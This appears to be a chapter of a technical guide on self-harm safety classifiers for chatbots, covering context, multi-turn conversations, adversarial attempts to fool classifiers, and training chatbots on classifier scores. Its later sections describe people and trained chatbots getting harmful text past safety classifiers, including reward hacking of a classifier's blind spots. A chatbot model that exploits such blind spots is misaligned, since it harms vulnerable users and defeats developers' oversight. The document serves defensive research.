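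The experiments covered English prompts and many kinds of harm, but the paper's summary of its harm categories doesn't mention self-harm. Developers could try something similar for chatbot replies by asking annotators, before they label a reply, to write down what it encourages the user to do. An annotator who has written "approves of the user's plan" may be less likely to call the reply harmless. This would take longer, and the experiments didn't test it on replies.

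### Information that isn't in the text

Ferrao and colleagues told the students to infer a user's intent only from the prompt. This was sensible for their purpose, but two users who send identical prompts for different reasons should therefore get the same description and label.

Ambiguous text is harder to classify when the classifier reads only the chatbot's reply. Suppose a chatbot gives the same accurate answer about the safety of a medicine in 1,000 conversations. In 50 of them, the user had earlier disclosed an intent to hurt themselves, which makes the answer harmful under the developer's definition. The classifier gives all 1,000 replies the same score because their text is identical. Depending on where the threshold is set, it either misses all 50 harmful replies or wrongly flags the 950 harmless ones.

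The best score a classifier can give these replies is 0.05, since 5% of them are harmful. More training data would bring the score closer to 0.05, and better annotators would make the 5% estimate more accurate, but neither could separate the 50 harmful replies from the 950 harmless ones. By the threshold formula from the previous section, flagging all 1,000 is better only if a miss is more than 19 times as bad as a false flag. That might be true if the flag only adds a helpline number, but it is less likely if the flag blocks an answer that 950 people needed.

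Context can separate the two groups. Suppose 40 of the 50 users disclosed their intent in the current conversation and the other 10 did so in an earlier one. A classifier given the whole current conversation might detect 90% of the 40 disclosures and wrongly detect intent in 2% of the 950 harmless cases. It would then flag 36 harmful replies and 19 harmless ones. It would miss 14 harmful replies, 10 of which could be caught only with information from an earlier conversation.

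The annotators have to see the context too. If they label replies without the conversation, they will mark the answer harmless all 1,000 times, and a classifier trained on those labels will learn to ignore the disclosure even if the disclosure is in its input. If annotators see the conversation but the classifier sees only the reply, the 50 harmful labels will look like random mistakes. A developer who adds context therefore has to relabel the affected examples as well as change the classifier's input.

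Even a classifier that reads more of what users have written will lack some information, because a user may never disclose any intent, or may disclose it only to a friend. Reading more also takes more computation and intrudes further on users' privacy. For facts that are useful to many people and dangerous to a few, it may be better for the chatbot to include safety information in every answer than to rely on a classifier to identify the few.

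### Who is meant, and when

Context also helps a classifier identify whose self-harm a text is about. Qadir and colleagues' model detected whether a message mentioned self-harm with 99% accuracy. Accuracy fell to 89% when the model had to distinguish messages about the writer from those about somebody else and from exaggerations, such as complaints about homework. It rose to 91% when the model was given the surrounding exchange of about 15 to 20 messages.

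| Category | Recall, single message | Recall, with context | Precision, single message | Precision, with context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About the writer | 73% | 79% | 86% | 83% |
| About somebody else | 78% | 95% | 86% | 90% |
| Exaggeration | 97% | 94% | 90% | 94% |

Context helped most with messages about other people. For messages about the writer, which matter most for safety, context raised recall by six percentage points and lowered precision by three. The model still missed about one in five of these messages.

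The researchers also analyzed 83 errors. In 39 of these, the model mistook a writer's disclosure about themselves for exaggeration, probably because young people often joke about dying. It made the opposite mistake in 15 cases. Exaggeration may also have been the most common category in the data, which would make it the model's safest guess, but the paper's text and one of its tables are inconsistent on whether it was.

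In several examples, the other person's response showed what a message meant. A friend's alarmed reply showed that one message, which the model had classed as an exaggeration, was serious. In another exchange, laughter and a mention that food had coloured the writer's finger showed that nobody was hurt. A third message warned against suicide, and the model treated it as being about the people talking until later messages showed that they were discussing the death of someone they knew.

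A chatbot's replies may be less useful as context than friends' replies on Instagram. Friends' alarm or laughter reflects what they know about each other, but a chatbot has only the text. If it mistakes a serious message for a joke, its cheerful reply could lead the classifier to make the same mistake. Developers should therefore measure how much context helps in chatbot conversations before assuming that it helps as much as it does on Instagram.

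A chatbot's reply may repeat a user's despairing words to disagree with them, or describe what a character in a story does. Without the user's message, a classifier may treat a quotation as the chatbot's own advice. This is one reason many guard models read the prompt and the reply together.

Classifiers can also confuse past and present. Qadir and colleagues' categories don't distinguish between the two, and their examples of messages about the writer include someone recalling what they had thought as a child. A classifier trained on that category can't be expected to tell a memory from a current danger, however accurate it is. CRADLE Bench, by contrast, has separate labels for past and ongoing self-harm.

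A mention of past self-harm isn't always safe, since someone who has hurt themselves before may be at risk again. In Sword Health's system, the second check rejects a flag on a past event only if the rest of the conversation shows no sign of current risk. The same reply can be supportive when a user is describing their recovery and harmful when they are considering self-harm again, so the classifier has to distinguish the two situations.

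### Private codes and other languages

Some users refer to self-harm in ways that no training set could include. Stamatis and colleagues describe a user of the mental-health chatbot Ash who had invented a private code in which shapes and symbols stood for things such as suicidal thoughts and scars, and colours showed how close the user felt to acting. Later, the user sent messages written only in the code. Ash's classifier didn't flag them because they didn't explicitly mention self-harm or suicide, but the chatbot recognised the code and gave the user crisis resources.

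The classifier missed the meaning of the later messages because it couldn't see the user's explanation of the code. An annotator who saw only those messages would have missed it too. More labelled data from other users wouldn't have helped, since the code belonged to one person. The remedy is to let the classifier read the explanation, which also requires some form of memory when the explanation is in an older conversation.

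The case also shows the value of two detectors that make different mistakes. Ash's classifier reads only users' messages, not the chatbot's replies, so it couldn't benefit from the chatbot's better understanding. A system could send a conversation for a second check whenever the chatbot offers crisis resources and the classifier has flagged nothing. This wouldn't help when the chatbot also misses the coded meaning, or when the chatbot itself gives the harmful advice.

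Widely used slang is easier to deal with because examples appear in traffic and annotators can learn it. But it changes, so the developer has to keep collecting new examples and asking people who use the slang what it means. Otherwise, adults labelling teenagers' messages may agree with each other and still be wrong.

Three problems can cause errors in languages other than English. The classifier may have seen too few examples, annotators may not speak the language well enough to recognise an indirect suggestion, and a translation may lose the tone that made a remark a joke. Only about 5% of the training samples for OpenAI's first moderation model were in languages other than English. Markov and colleagues had not rigorously tested the model on those languages because nearly all of their traffic was in English.

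Later models have had more multilingual training, but much of the evidence on ambiguous text still comes from English. Ferrao and colleagues used only English prompts. Qadir and colleagues used messages that an earlier project had collected from English speakers, and they removed words in non-Latin scripts, so their accuracy figures don't apply to a teenager who switches between English and, say, Arabic or Korean. A developer should measure recall and the false positive rate separately for each language the chatbot is available in, because an average over all traffic would mostly reflect English and could hide a complete failure in a less common one.

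### Advice spread over several turns

*Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* describes harmful conversations that violate the rules as a whole even though each exchange, judged alone, stays below the threshold. The user's aim may drift from an innocent subject to a dangerous one, the chatbot may become less likely to refuse, or separate answers may add up to something it would have refused to give if asked directly.

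It is hard to tell from the scores of single replies whether the replies are dangerous together. Suppose a simple rule flags a conversation when the chance that at least one reply is harmful exceeds 0.5. If eight replies each score 0.1, and the scores are calibrated and independent, that chance is 1 − 0.9⁸, or 57%, so the rule flags the conversation. But it would eventually flag any conversation with enough replies. A conversation about gardening in which each reply scored only 0.01 would be flagged after 69 replies. The rule would therefore flag long conversations for their length, and it still wouldn't measure whether the replies were dangerous in combination.

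Researchers tracked how far a conversation had moved from its original subject, how much sensitive information it had accumulated, and whether the chatbot was refusing less often. A fixed formula combining these signals had an AUROC of only about 0.60 on their synthetic conversations, not much better than guessing. A small model trained on such conversations did far better, even on conversations written by people.

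Existing guard models can also read a whole conversation. On the human-written conversations, Qwen3Guard's AUROC stayed at 0.997, while Llama Guard 3's fell to 0.695. Size doesn't explain the difference, since the Llama version was larger, with one billion weights compared with 0.6 billion for the Qwen version.

Even the human-written test may have been too easy for some models. The 750 harmful conversations came from a collection of deliberate attacks and the 222 harmless ones came from ordinary chats that users had shared, so a model could separate them partly by style. The researchers had already found a worse flaw in the collection of attacks. All its gradual attacks had three user messages and all its comparison conversations had one, so counting messages would have given a perfect score. To correct this, they chose harmless chats with three messages. The test covered all kinds of harm,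 so it doesn't show how well any of the models detects self-harm advice.

*Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* reports how well Sword Health's system detected self-harm risk in 662 conversations between chatbots and simulated patients, which five psychologists labelled message by message. The system reads each new user message together with everything before it. It detected 91% of the conversations with a self-harm risk and raised no false self-harm alarms (a specificity of 1.00). Its recall didn't fall noticeably in longer conversations.

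The specificity of 1.00 applies only to self-harm. The system also screens for risk of harm to others, and across both categories its specificity was 0.85, so it wrongly flagged about 15% of the safe conversations. The 6% false positive rate on real Reddit posts is a reason to doubt that the self-harm specificity would stay that high outside the simulation. Most of the researchers work for Sword Health.

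The system first flagged conversations an average of 1.90 turns after the psychologists did, although the median difference was zero. At least half of the conversations therefore had no delay, and longer delays in the others raised the average. If exactly half had no delay, the rest would have averaged about 3.8 turns, enough time for a chatbot to give several unsuitable replies.

Part of the delay comes from the labeling rule. The researchers counted a message as risky if even one psychologist had flagged it, so the system had to match the most cautious psychologist in every conversation. When the psychologists disagreed about where the risk began, they differed by 1.97 turns on average. A delay of one or two turns is therefore within the range of expert disagreement, but a much longer one isn't.

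In this system, a confirmed flag adds instructions to the chatbot's prompt about how to respond to the risk, but doesn't block anything. If the risk is unclear, the chatbot first asks the user what they mean. With these instructions, the estimated chance that psychologists would approve of how the chatbot handled the risk rose from 63% to 89% for GPT-5 and from 28% to 88% for the smaller Qwen3.5. Asking the user is often the most direct way to resolve an ambiguous message, because the answer can supply information that no training data contains.

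The system judges users' messages, so it would still need a separate check for harmful advice in the replies. That check should read the conversation as well, and the developer should measure how many replies reach the user before the first flag. Even if a classifier eventually flags 91% of harmful conversations, a flag raised after the chatbot has given the advice can trigger help for the user but can't prevent the harmful reply.

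## Text optimised against the classifier

Developers usually measure recall on texts that nobody chose for their effect on the classifier. That figure is a poor guide to how well the classifier catches texts chosen to get past it. Suppose a classifier has 95% recall on random wordings of a harmful reply. If a person tries 50 wordings, and each has an independent 5% chance of passing, at least one will pass 92% of the time. Real attempts resemble each other, which lowers the chance of success for a person who keeps repeating one idea, but a person who learns from each failure may need far fewer than 50 attempts.

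Some users look for requests that lead a chatbot to give self-harm advice in a form the classifier misses. A developer can also produce such text accidentally by using the classifier's score to choose among the chatbot's drafts or to train the chatbot.

### People who try to fool the classifier

The usual defence against deliberate attempts to fool the classifier is adversarial training. People write texts that fool it, annotators label them, and the developer adds them to the training data. Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019), in *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, used an early version of this method on offensive messages. They trained a classifier on comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, then ran three rounds in which crowdworkers tried to write offensive messages that it would label as safe. They retrained the classifier after each round. Crowdworkers could earn up to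 five points for fooling it, with two tries for each point. They averaged 4.56 points in the first round, 2.56 in the second and 1.6 in the third.

The classifier might have improved just because it had seen more offensive messages. To check, the researchers trained another classifier on an equal number of messages that crowdworkers had written without trying to fool a classifier. The table shows each classifier's F1 score on three kinds of test message.

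| Training data | Wikipedia comments | Ordinary offensive messages | Messages written to fool a classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia only | 83.3 | 68.1 | 0 |
| Wikipedia and ordinary messages | 82.1 | 88.0 | 41.8 |
| Wikipedia and adversarial messages | 78.0 | 83.7 | 67.6 |

The zero is by design, since the researchers kept only messages that the first classifier had passed. Adversarial examples raised F1 on the hardest messages by 26 points more than ordinary examples did, but lowered it by about four points on each of the other tests.

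1% to 3% of the crowdworkers' adversarial messages contained profanity, compared with about 18% of the ordinary offensive ones. The adversarial messages relied more on negation and figures of speech. When the researchers let crowdworkers reply within a conversation, their average score rose again, to 2.89. A message that is harmless on its own can be harmful as a reply, such as a "yes" to someone who has asked whether to hurt themselves.

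### Redwood's experiment on injuries in fiction

The controlled experiment closest to training a self-harm classifier comes from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, though its classifier detected injuries in fiction. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) wanted a system that could continue a story without ever injuring a character. A language model read three sentences of fan fiction and wrote a fourth, which a classifier rejected if it introduced an injury or made an earlier one worse.

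1. Contractors labelled about 166,000 snippets as injurious, non-injurious or "Unsure". The researchers counted "Unsure" as injurious, to make the classifier cautious.
2. They fine-tuned DeBERTa, an encoder with about 0.3 billion weights, on these labels. This was the baseline.
3. In the first adversarial round, contractors wrote snippets that they considered injurious but that scored below 0.05.
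4. In the second, GPT-3 paraphrased those snippets, and the researchers kept the paraphrases that the classifier passed.
5. In the third, contractors rewrote snippets with a helper tool that highlighted the words with the most influence on the score and suggested replacements.

The researchers trained a new classifier after each round. They removed an original snippet for every adversarial one they added, so any improvement came from the kind of example rather than the amount of data.

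| | Baseline | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to find a failure, with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Average time to find a failure, without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Injurious snippets missed in an ordinary test | 2 of 2,447 | 2 of 2,447 |
| Harmless snippets rejected in that test | 25.5% | 24.5% |

Adversarial training roughly doubled the time a contractor needed to find a failure, but this gain was modest and the helper tool cancelled much of it. With the tool, a contractor took 26 minutes to fool the final classifier, only a little longer than it took to fool the baseline without the tool.

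One classifier took twice as long to fool as the other, but the ordinary test couldn't distinguish them. Ziegler and colleagues chose a threshold of about 0.002, aiming for the lowest that didn't noticeably worsen the stories. At that threshold, the baseline already missed only 2 of 2,447 injurious snippets, so adversarial training had almost nothing left to improve.

Such a low threshold also made the classifier reject about a quarter of harmless snippets. This did little damage to the stories, because the language model could write another sentence. People who compared filtered sentences with unfiltered ones preferred the filtered ones about half the time. A chatbot replying to a suicidal user has less freedom, because nearly every good reply has to mention suicide. A threshold of 0.002 might reject every good reply.

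Ziegler and colleagues found that the failures left after adversarial training more often implied an injury than stated it. In a sample of ten failures per classifier, the worst for the baseline revealed that a character had lost a hand, while the worst for the final classifier only hinted that a character had died earlier. However, a single researcher rated the samples, and the contractors had a reason to write borderline text because their task was to lower a snippet's score while keeping it injurious.

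Daniel Ziegler, one of the researchers, later wrote as dmz (2022) in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* that the project had fallen well short of its goal and that the tone of its first blog post had been "too positive". Adversarial training hadn't reduced the failure rate on random snippets or eliminated severe failures. After the paper came out, a colleague spent about 40 minutes with the tool and produced a snippet with a graphic, explicit death. The final classifier scored it at 0.1%, low enough to pass.

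Ziegler also reported that the classifier had barely learned from the adversarial examples. At a threshold of 0.5, it would have passed more than 99% of the held-out tool-assisted rewrites, though most were injurious. He suspected that much of the apparent gain came from recognising signs of the contractors' rewrites, which wouldn't help against other kinds of attack. He partly blamed the small model and the project's methods, and didn't think the result showed that adversarial training can't work.

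### What passes a filter

Even without an attacker, the harmful texts that pass a filter are the ones its classifier misses. For example, if a chatbot writes 10,000 drafts, 1% of them harmful, and the classifier catches 95% of the harmful drafts and rejects 25% of the safe ones, then 5 harmful drafts and 7,425 safe ones pass the filter.

- Of the 100 harmful drafts, 5 pass.
- Of the 9,900 safe drafts, 7,425 pass.
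- The harmful share of accepted drafts is 5 / 7,430, or about 0.07%.

The filter has made harmful replies about 15 times rarer, and every harmful reply that remains is one the classifier missed. Checking the accepted replies with the same classifier and threshold would therefore find none of them.

Results on particular requests can also be much worse than the average of 0.07%. For example, 90% of the chatbot's drafts for one request might be harmful. If the system writes one draft and shows a fallback message whenever the classifier rejects it, the user receives harmful text 4.5% of the time. If the system instead keeps drafting until the classifier accepts a draft, each draft has a 4.5% chance of being harmful and accepted and a 7.5% chance of being safe and accepted, so the user receives harmful text 37.5% of the time. Redrafting suits stories, but for self-harm a developer should limit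 the number of attempts and then use a fallback message.

Ziegler and colleagues allowed for this effect by giving more weight to prompts whose continuations the classifier usually rejected. They estimated that about 3 in 100,000 sentences that passed the baseline classifier were injurious, compared with about 2 in 100,000 that passed the final one. The two estimates are too uncertain to show a difference.

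### Training a chatbot on the score

Training a chatbot on the classifier's score changes which replies it writes, whereas filtering leaves the chatbot unchanged. In reinforcement learning, the chatbot writes several replies to a prompt and a program gives each one a reward, such as 1 minus its self-harm score. Training then makes replies with high rewards more likely. Developers often add a penalty for moving too far from the original chatbot. If the penalty has weight β, ideal training would multiply each reply's original probability by e^(reward/β), then rescale the probabilities to add up to 1.

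The invented example below shows how this can go wrong. The classifier scores supportive replies slightly higher than indirect encouragement because the supportive replies mention suicide by name.

| Kind of reply | Score | Share before training | Share with β = 0.05 | Share with β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit instructions | 0.90 | 10% | about 0% | about 0% |
| Indirect encouragement | 0.05 | 5% | 14% | 90% |
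| Supportive reply | 0.10 | 85% | 86% | 10% |

With the weaker penalty, the average score falls from 0.18 to 0.06, which looks like a large improvement, but the share of harmful replies rises from 15% to 90%. Real training doesn't go this far, though it pushes in the same direction whenever harmful replies that the classifier misses score lower than good replies.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this kind of failure in reward models, which are trained like classifiers but predict which of two replies people would prefer. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a large reward model in place of people. They trained smaller reward models to imitate the large one, then optimised a language model's replies to score highly on the smaller ones. The large model's score rose at first and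 later fell, even though the small model's score kept improving.

The decline also occurred when they left the language model unchanged and simply picked the highest-scoring of n replies. For that method, the true score followed

R = d(α − βd)

Here d measures how far the selected replies differ from ordinary ones, and α and β are constants that depend on the reward model (this β isn't the penalty weight above). For large n, d² is roughly ln n − 1. The true score peaks at d = α/(2β). If α were 1 and β were 0.25, picking from about 150 replies would give the highest true score, 1, while picking from 60,000 would lower it to 0.66.

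Gao and colleagues attribute part of the shortfall to random errors, since selecting for a high score also selects for errors that happen to raise the score. They blame the eventual decline mainly on replies that no longer resemble the reward model's training data. Larger reward models and more labels reduced the problem, while a penalty for moving away from the original language model had much the same effect as stopping optimisation earlier.

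Adding labels helps only slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found that the largest achievable gain grows roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of labelled comparisons, so going from 1,000 comparisons to a million would raise it by only about 41%. Skipping the reward model doesn't avoid the problem either. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports a similar rise and fall when developers train a chatbot directly on pairs of better and worse replies. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) attributes such failures to the reward being a compressed stand-in for what the developer wants.

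### Rewarding good replies as well as safe ones

One way to reduce the risk is to reward specific good qualities in addition to penalising harm. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, describe how OpenAI did this for four subjects, including self-harm. Their method breaks the desired behaviour into simple statements, such as that the reply declines the request or that it criticises the user. A language model estimates the probability that each statement is true of a reply, and the program calculates

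total reward = helpfulness reward + sum of (weight × probability)

When a user asks for a method of self-harm, the ideal reply acknowledges the user's emotional state and declines. In the invented example, a grading rule based on this could rank supportive replies above indirect encouragement, provided the grading model can tell them apart.

Explicit rules can also correct for annotators' mistakes. In one of OpenAI's experiments, some annotators preferred replies about self-harm that gave a US hotline number, which would be useless to people in other countries.

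Training with the rules produced an F1 of 97.1, compared with 91.7 for training on human feedback and 95.8 for training on helpfulness alone. This F1 combines safety with usefulness, so a chatbot that refused everything would score badly. The figures don't separate self-harm from the other three subjects. The results also depend heavily on the grading model. The largest one judged 93.6% of statements correctly, which still leaves errors that training can exploit, and the smallest judged only 43.8% correctly. The researchers measured this accuracy on the same 518 labelled replies they had used to refine the graders' instructions, so it is probably lower on new replies.

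### What newer training experiments found

*Jev-as-a-Reward* (Lee, Moon and colleagues, 2026) tested whether chatbots learn to exploit a safety classifier's errors. The researchers trained two small open chatbots with a reward based on the score from Jev, a commercial classifier that covers all kinds of harm. In a test before training, Jev confidently passed 30 of 267 harmful replies (11%) and never confidently flagged a harmless one. All of its confident errors therefore favoured harmful replies.

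Training still made the chatbots safer overall. In one version that also rewarded helpfulness, the share of standard harmful requests that succeeded against one chatbot fell from 28.7% to at most 3.3%. Lee and colleagues then used a separate guard model, Qwen3Guard, to identify harmful replies that Jev had confidently passed. These replies became rarer in all 11 training runs, and the decline was statistically significant in seven. But in most runs they made up a growing share of the remaining harmful replies, because the ones Jev could detect declined faster than the ones it missed.

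The form of the reward affected the results. In two runs, the researchers gave full reward to any reply scoring below 0.5 and none to the rest. The number of harmful replies that Jev confidently passed rose in both. A possible reason is that a reply scoring 0.49 earned as much as one scoring 0.01, so the reward did not discourage replies that scored just under the threshold. Developers who train on a self-harm score should therefore use the score itself, not the pass/fail flag.

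These results are more encouraging than the invented example, perhaps because the missed replies rarely scored better than good ones. But they come from short training runs of 300 steps, and Qwen3Guard may miss some of the same harm as Jev, which would then not appear in those counts. The researchers therefore also had OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b score the replies and had people label a sample. Lee and colleagues gave other language models ten replies that Jev had confidently passed but people had labelled harmful. Even the most advanced models caught at most one.

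### Accuracy on adversarial test sets

Guard models also do much worse on unfamiliar attacks than they do on average. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten of them on 1,445 prompts. The largest Qwen3Guard was the most accurate, at 85.3% overall, but its accuracy was 91.0% on prompts from public test sets and 33.8% on new ones. These figures imply that only about a tenth of the prompts were new, so the poor results on them lowered the overall accuracy by less than six percentage points.

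Young suspects that the models had seen some of the public prompts in training. The new prompts may also have been harder, which would produce a gap even if the models had seen none of the public ones. His test covered users' prompts and many kinds of harm, so 33.8% isn't an estimate of how often a classifier recognises self-harm advice in a reply. The gap still gives developers a reason to keep a private test set and replace part of it regularly.

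### Defences

Fresh adversarial data is the most direct defence. Gao and colleagues fitted a formula to reinforcement learning in which splitting the training into k rounds, and retraining the reward model on new labels in each, adds βd ln k to the true score. Four rounds add about 1.4βd compared with one, and doubling that gain takes 16 rounds. The formula assumes that each round works as well as the last, and new rounds don't remove the part of the shortfall caused by random errors.

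dmz also recommends retraining often. During Redwood's last round, contractors found simple tactics that worked and used them repeatedly, because the researchers updated the classifier only once. With small batches and frequent updates, the classifier might have learned those tactics early and forced contractors to look for others. He would also have rewarded them for severe failures instead of borderline ones. For self-harm advice, that means asking people to spend hours producing dangerous text, so a developer needs to limit their shifts and keep the results private.

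A second classifier helps if it makes different mistakes. Lee and colleagues found that of the 30 harmful replies Jev had confidently passed, Llama Guard 3 also missed 15, and another guard model, WildGuard, missed 16. If the errors had been independent, Llama Guard 3 would have missed only about 3, and it and Jev together would miss about 1% of the harmful replies instead of about 6%. Even 6% is about half of what Jev missed alone, but the second model adds its own false flags. Newer versions of the same classifier may help even less, since an update to Jev reduced its confident misses only from 30 to 29.

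Passing uncertain cases to a stronger model has a similar limit, because the classifier's confident errors are never passed on. Lee and colleagues could have cut Jev's confident misses from 11% to 1.9% of harmful replies by requiring more confidence before accepting its classifications, but Jev would then have passed on 63% of all replies. Developers should also keep at least one classifier out of the chatbot's training reward, because once a chatbot has trained on a classifier's score, a low score is no longer independent evidence that its replies are safe.

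People therefore have to read some of the replies that the classifier passes, and repeat this whenever the chatbot or the classifier changes. In the filter example, a reviewer would read about 1,500 accepted replies for each harmful one. Lee and colleagues had two annotators label 200 replies from the end of training, chosen according to whether Jev and Qwen3Guard had flagged them. Reviewers find more errors per hour when they read replies on which two classifiers disagree, but they also need a random sample of the replies that both pass, because classifiers often make the same errors.
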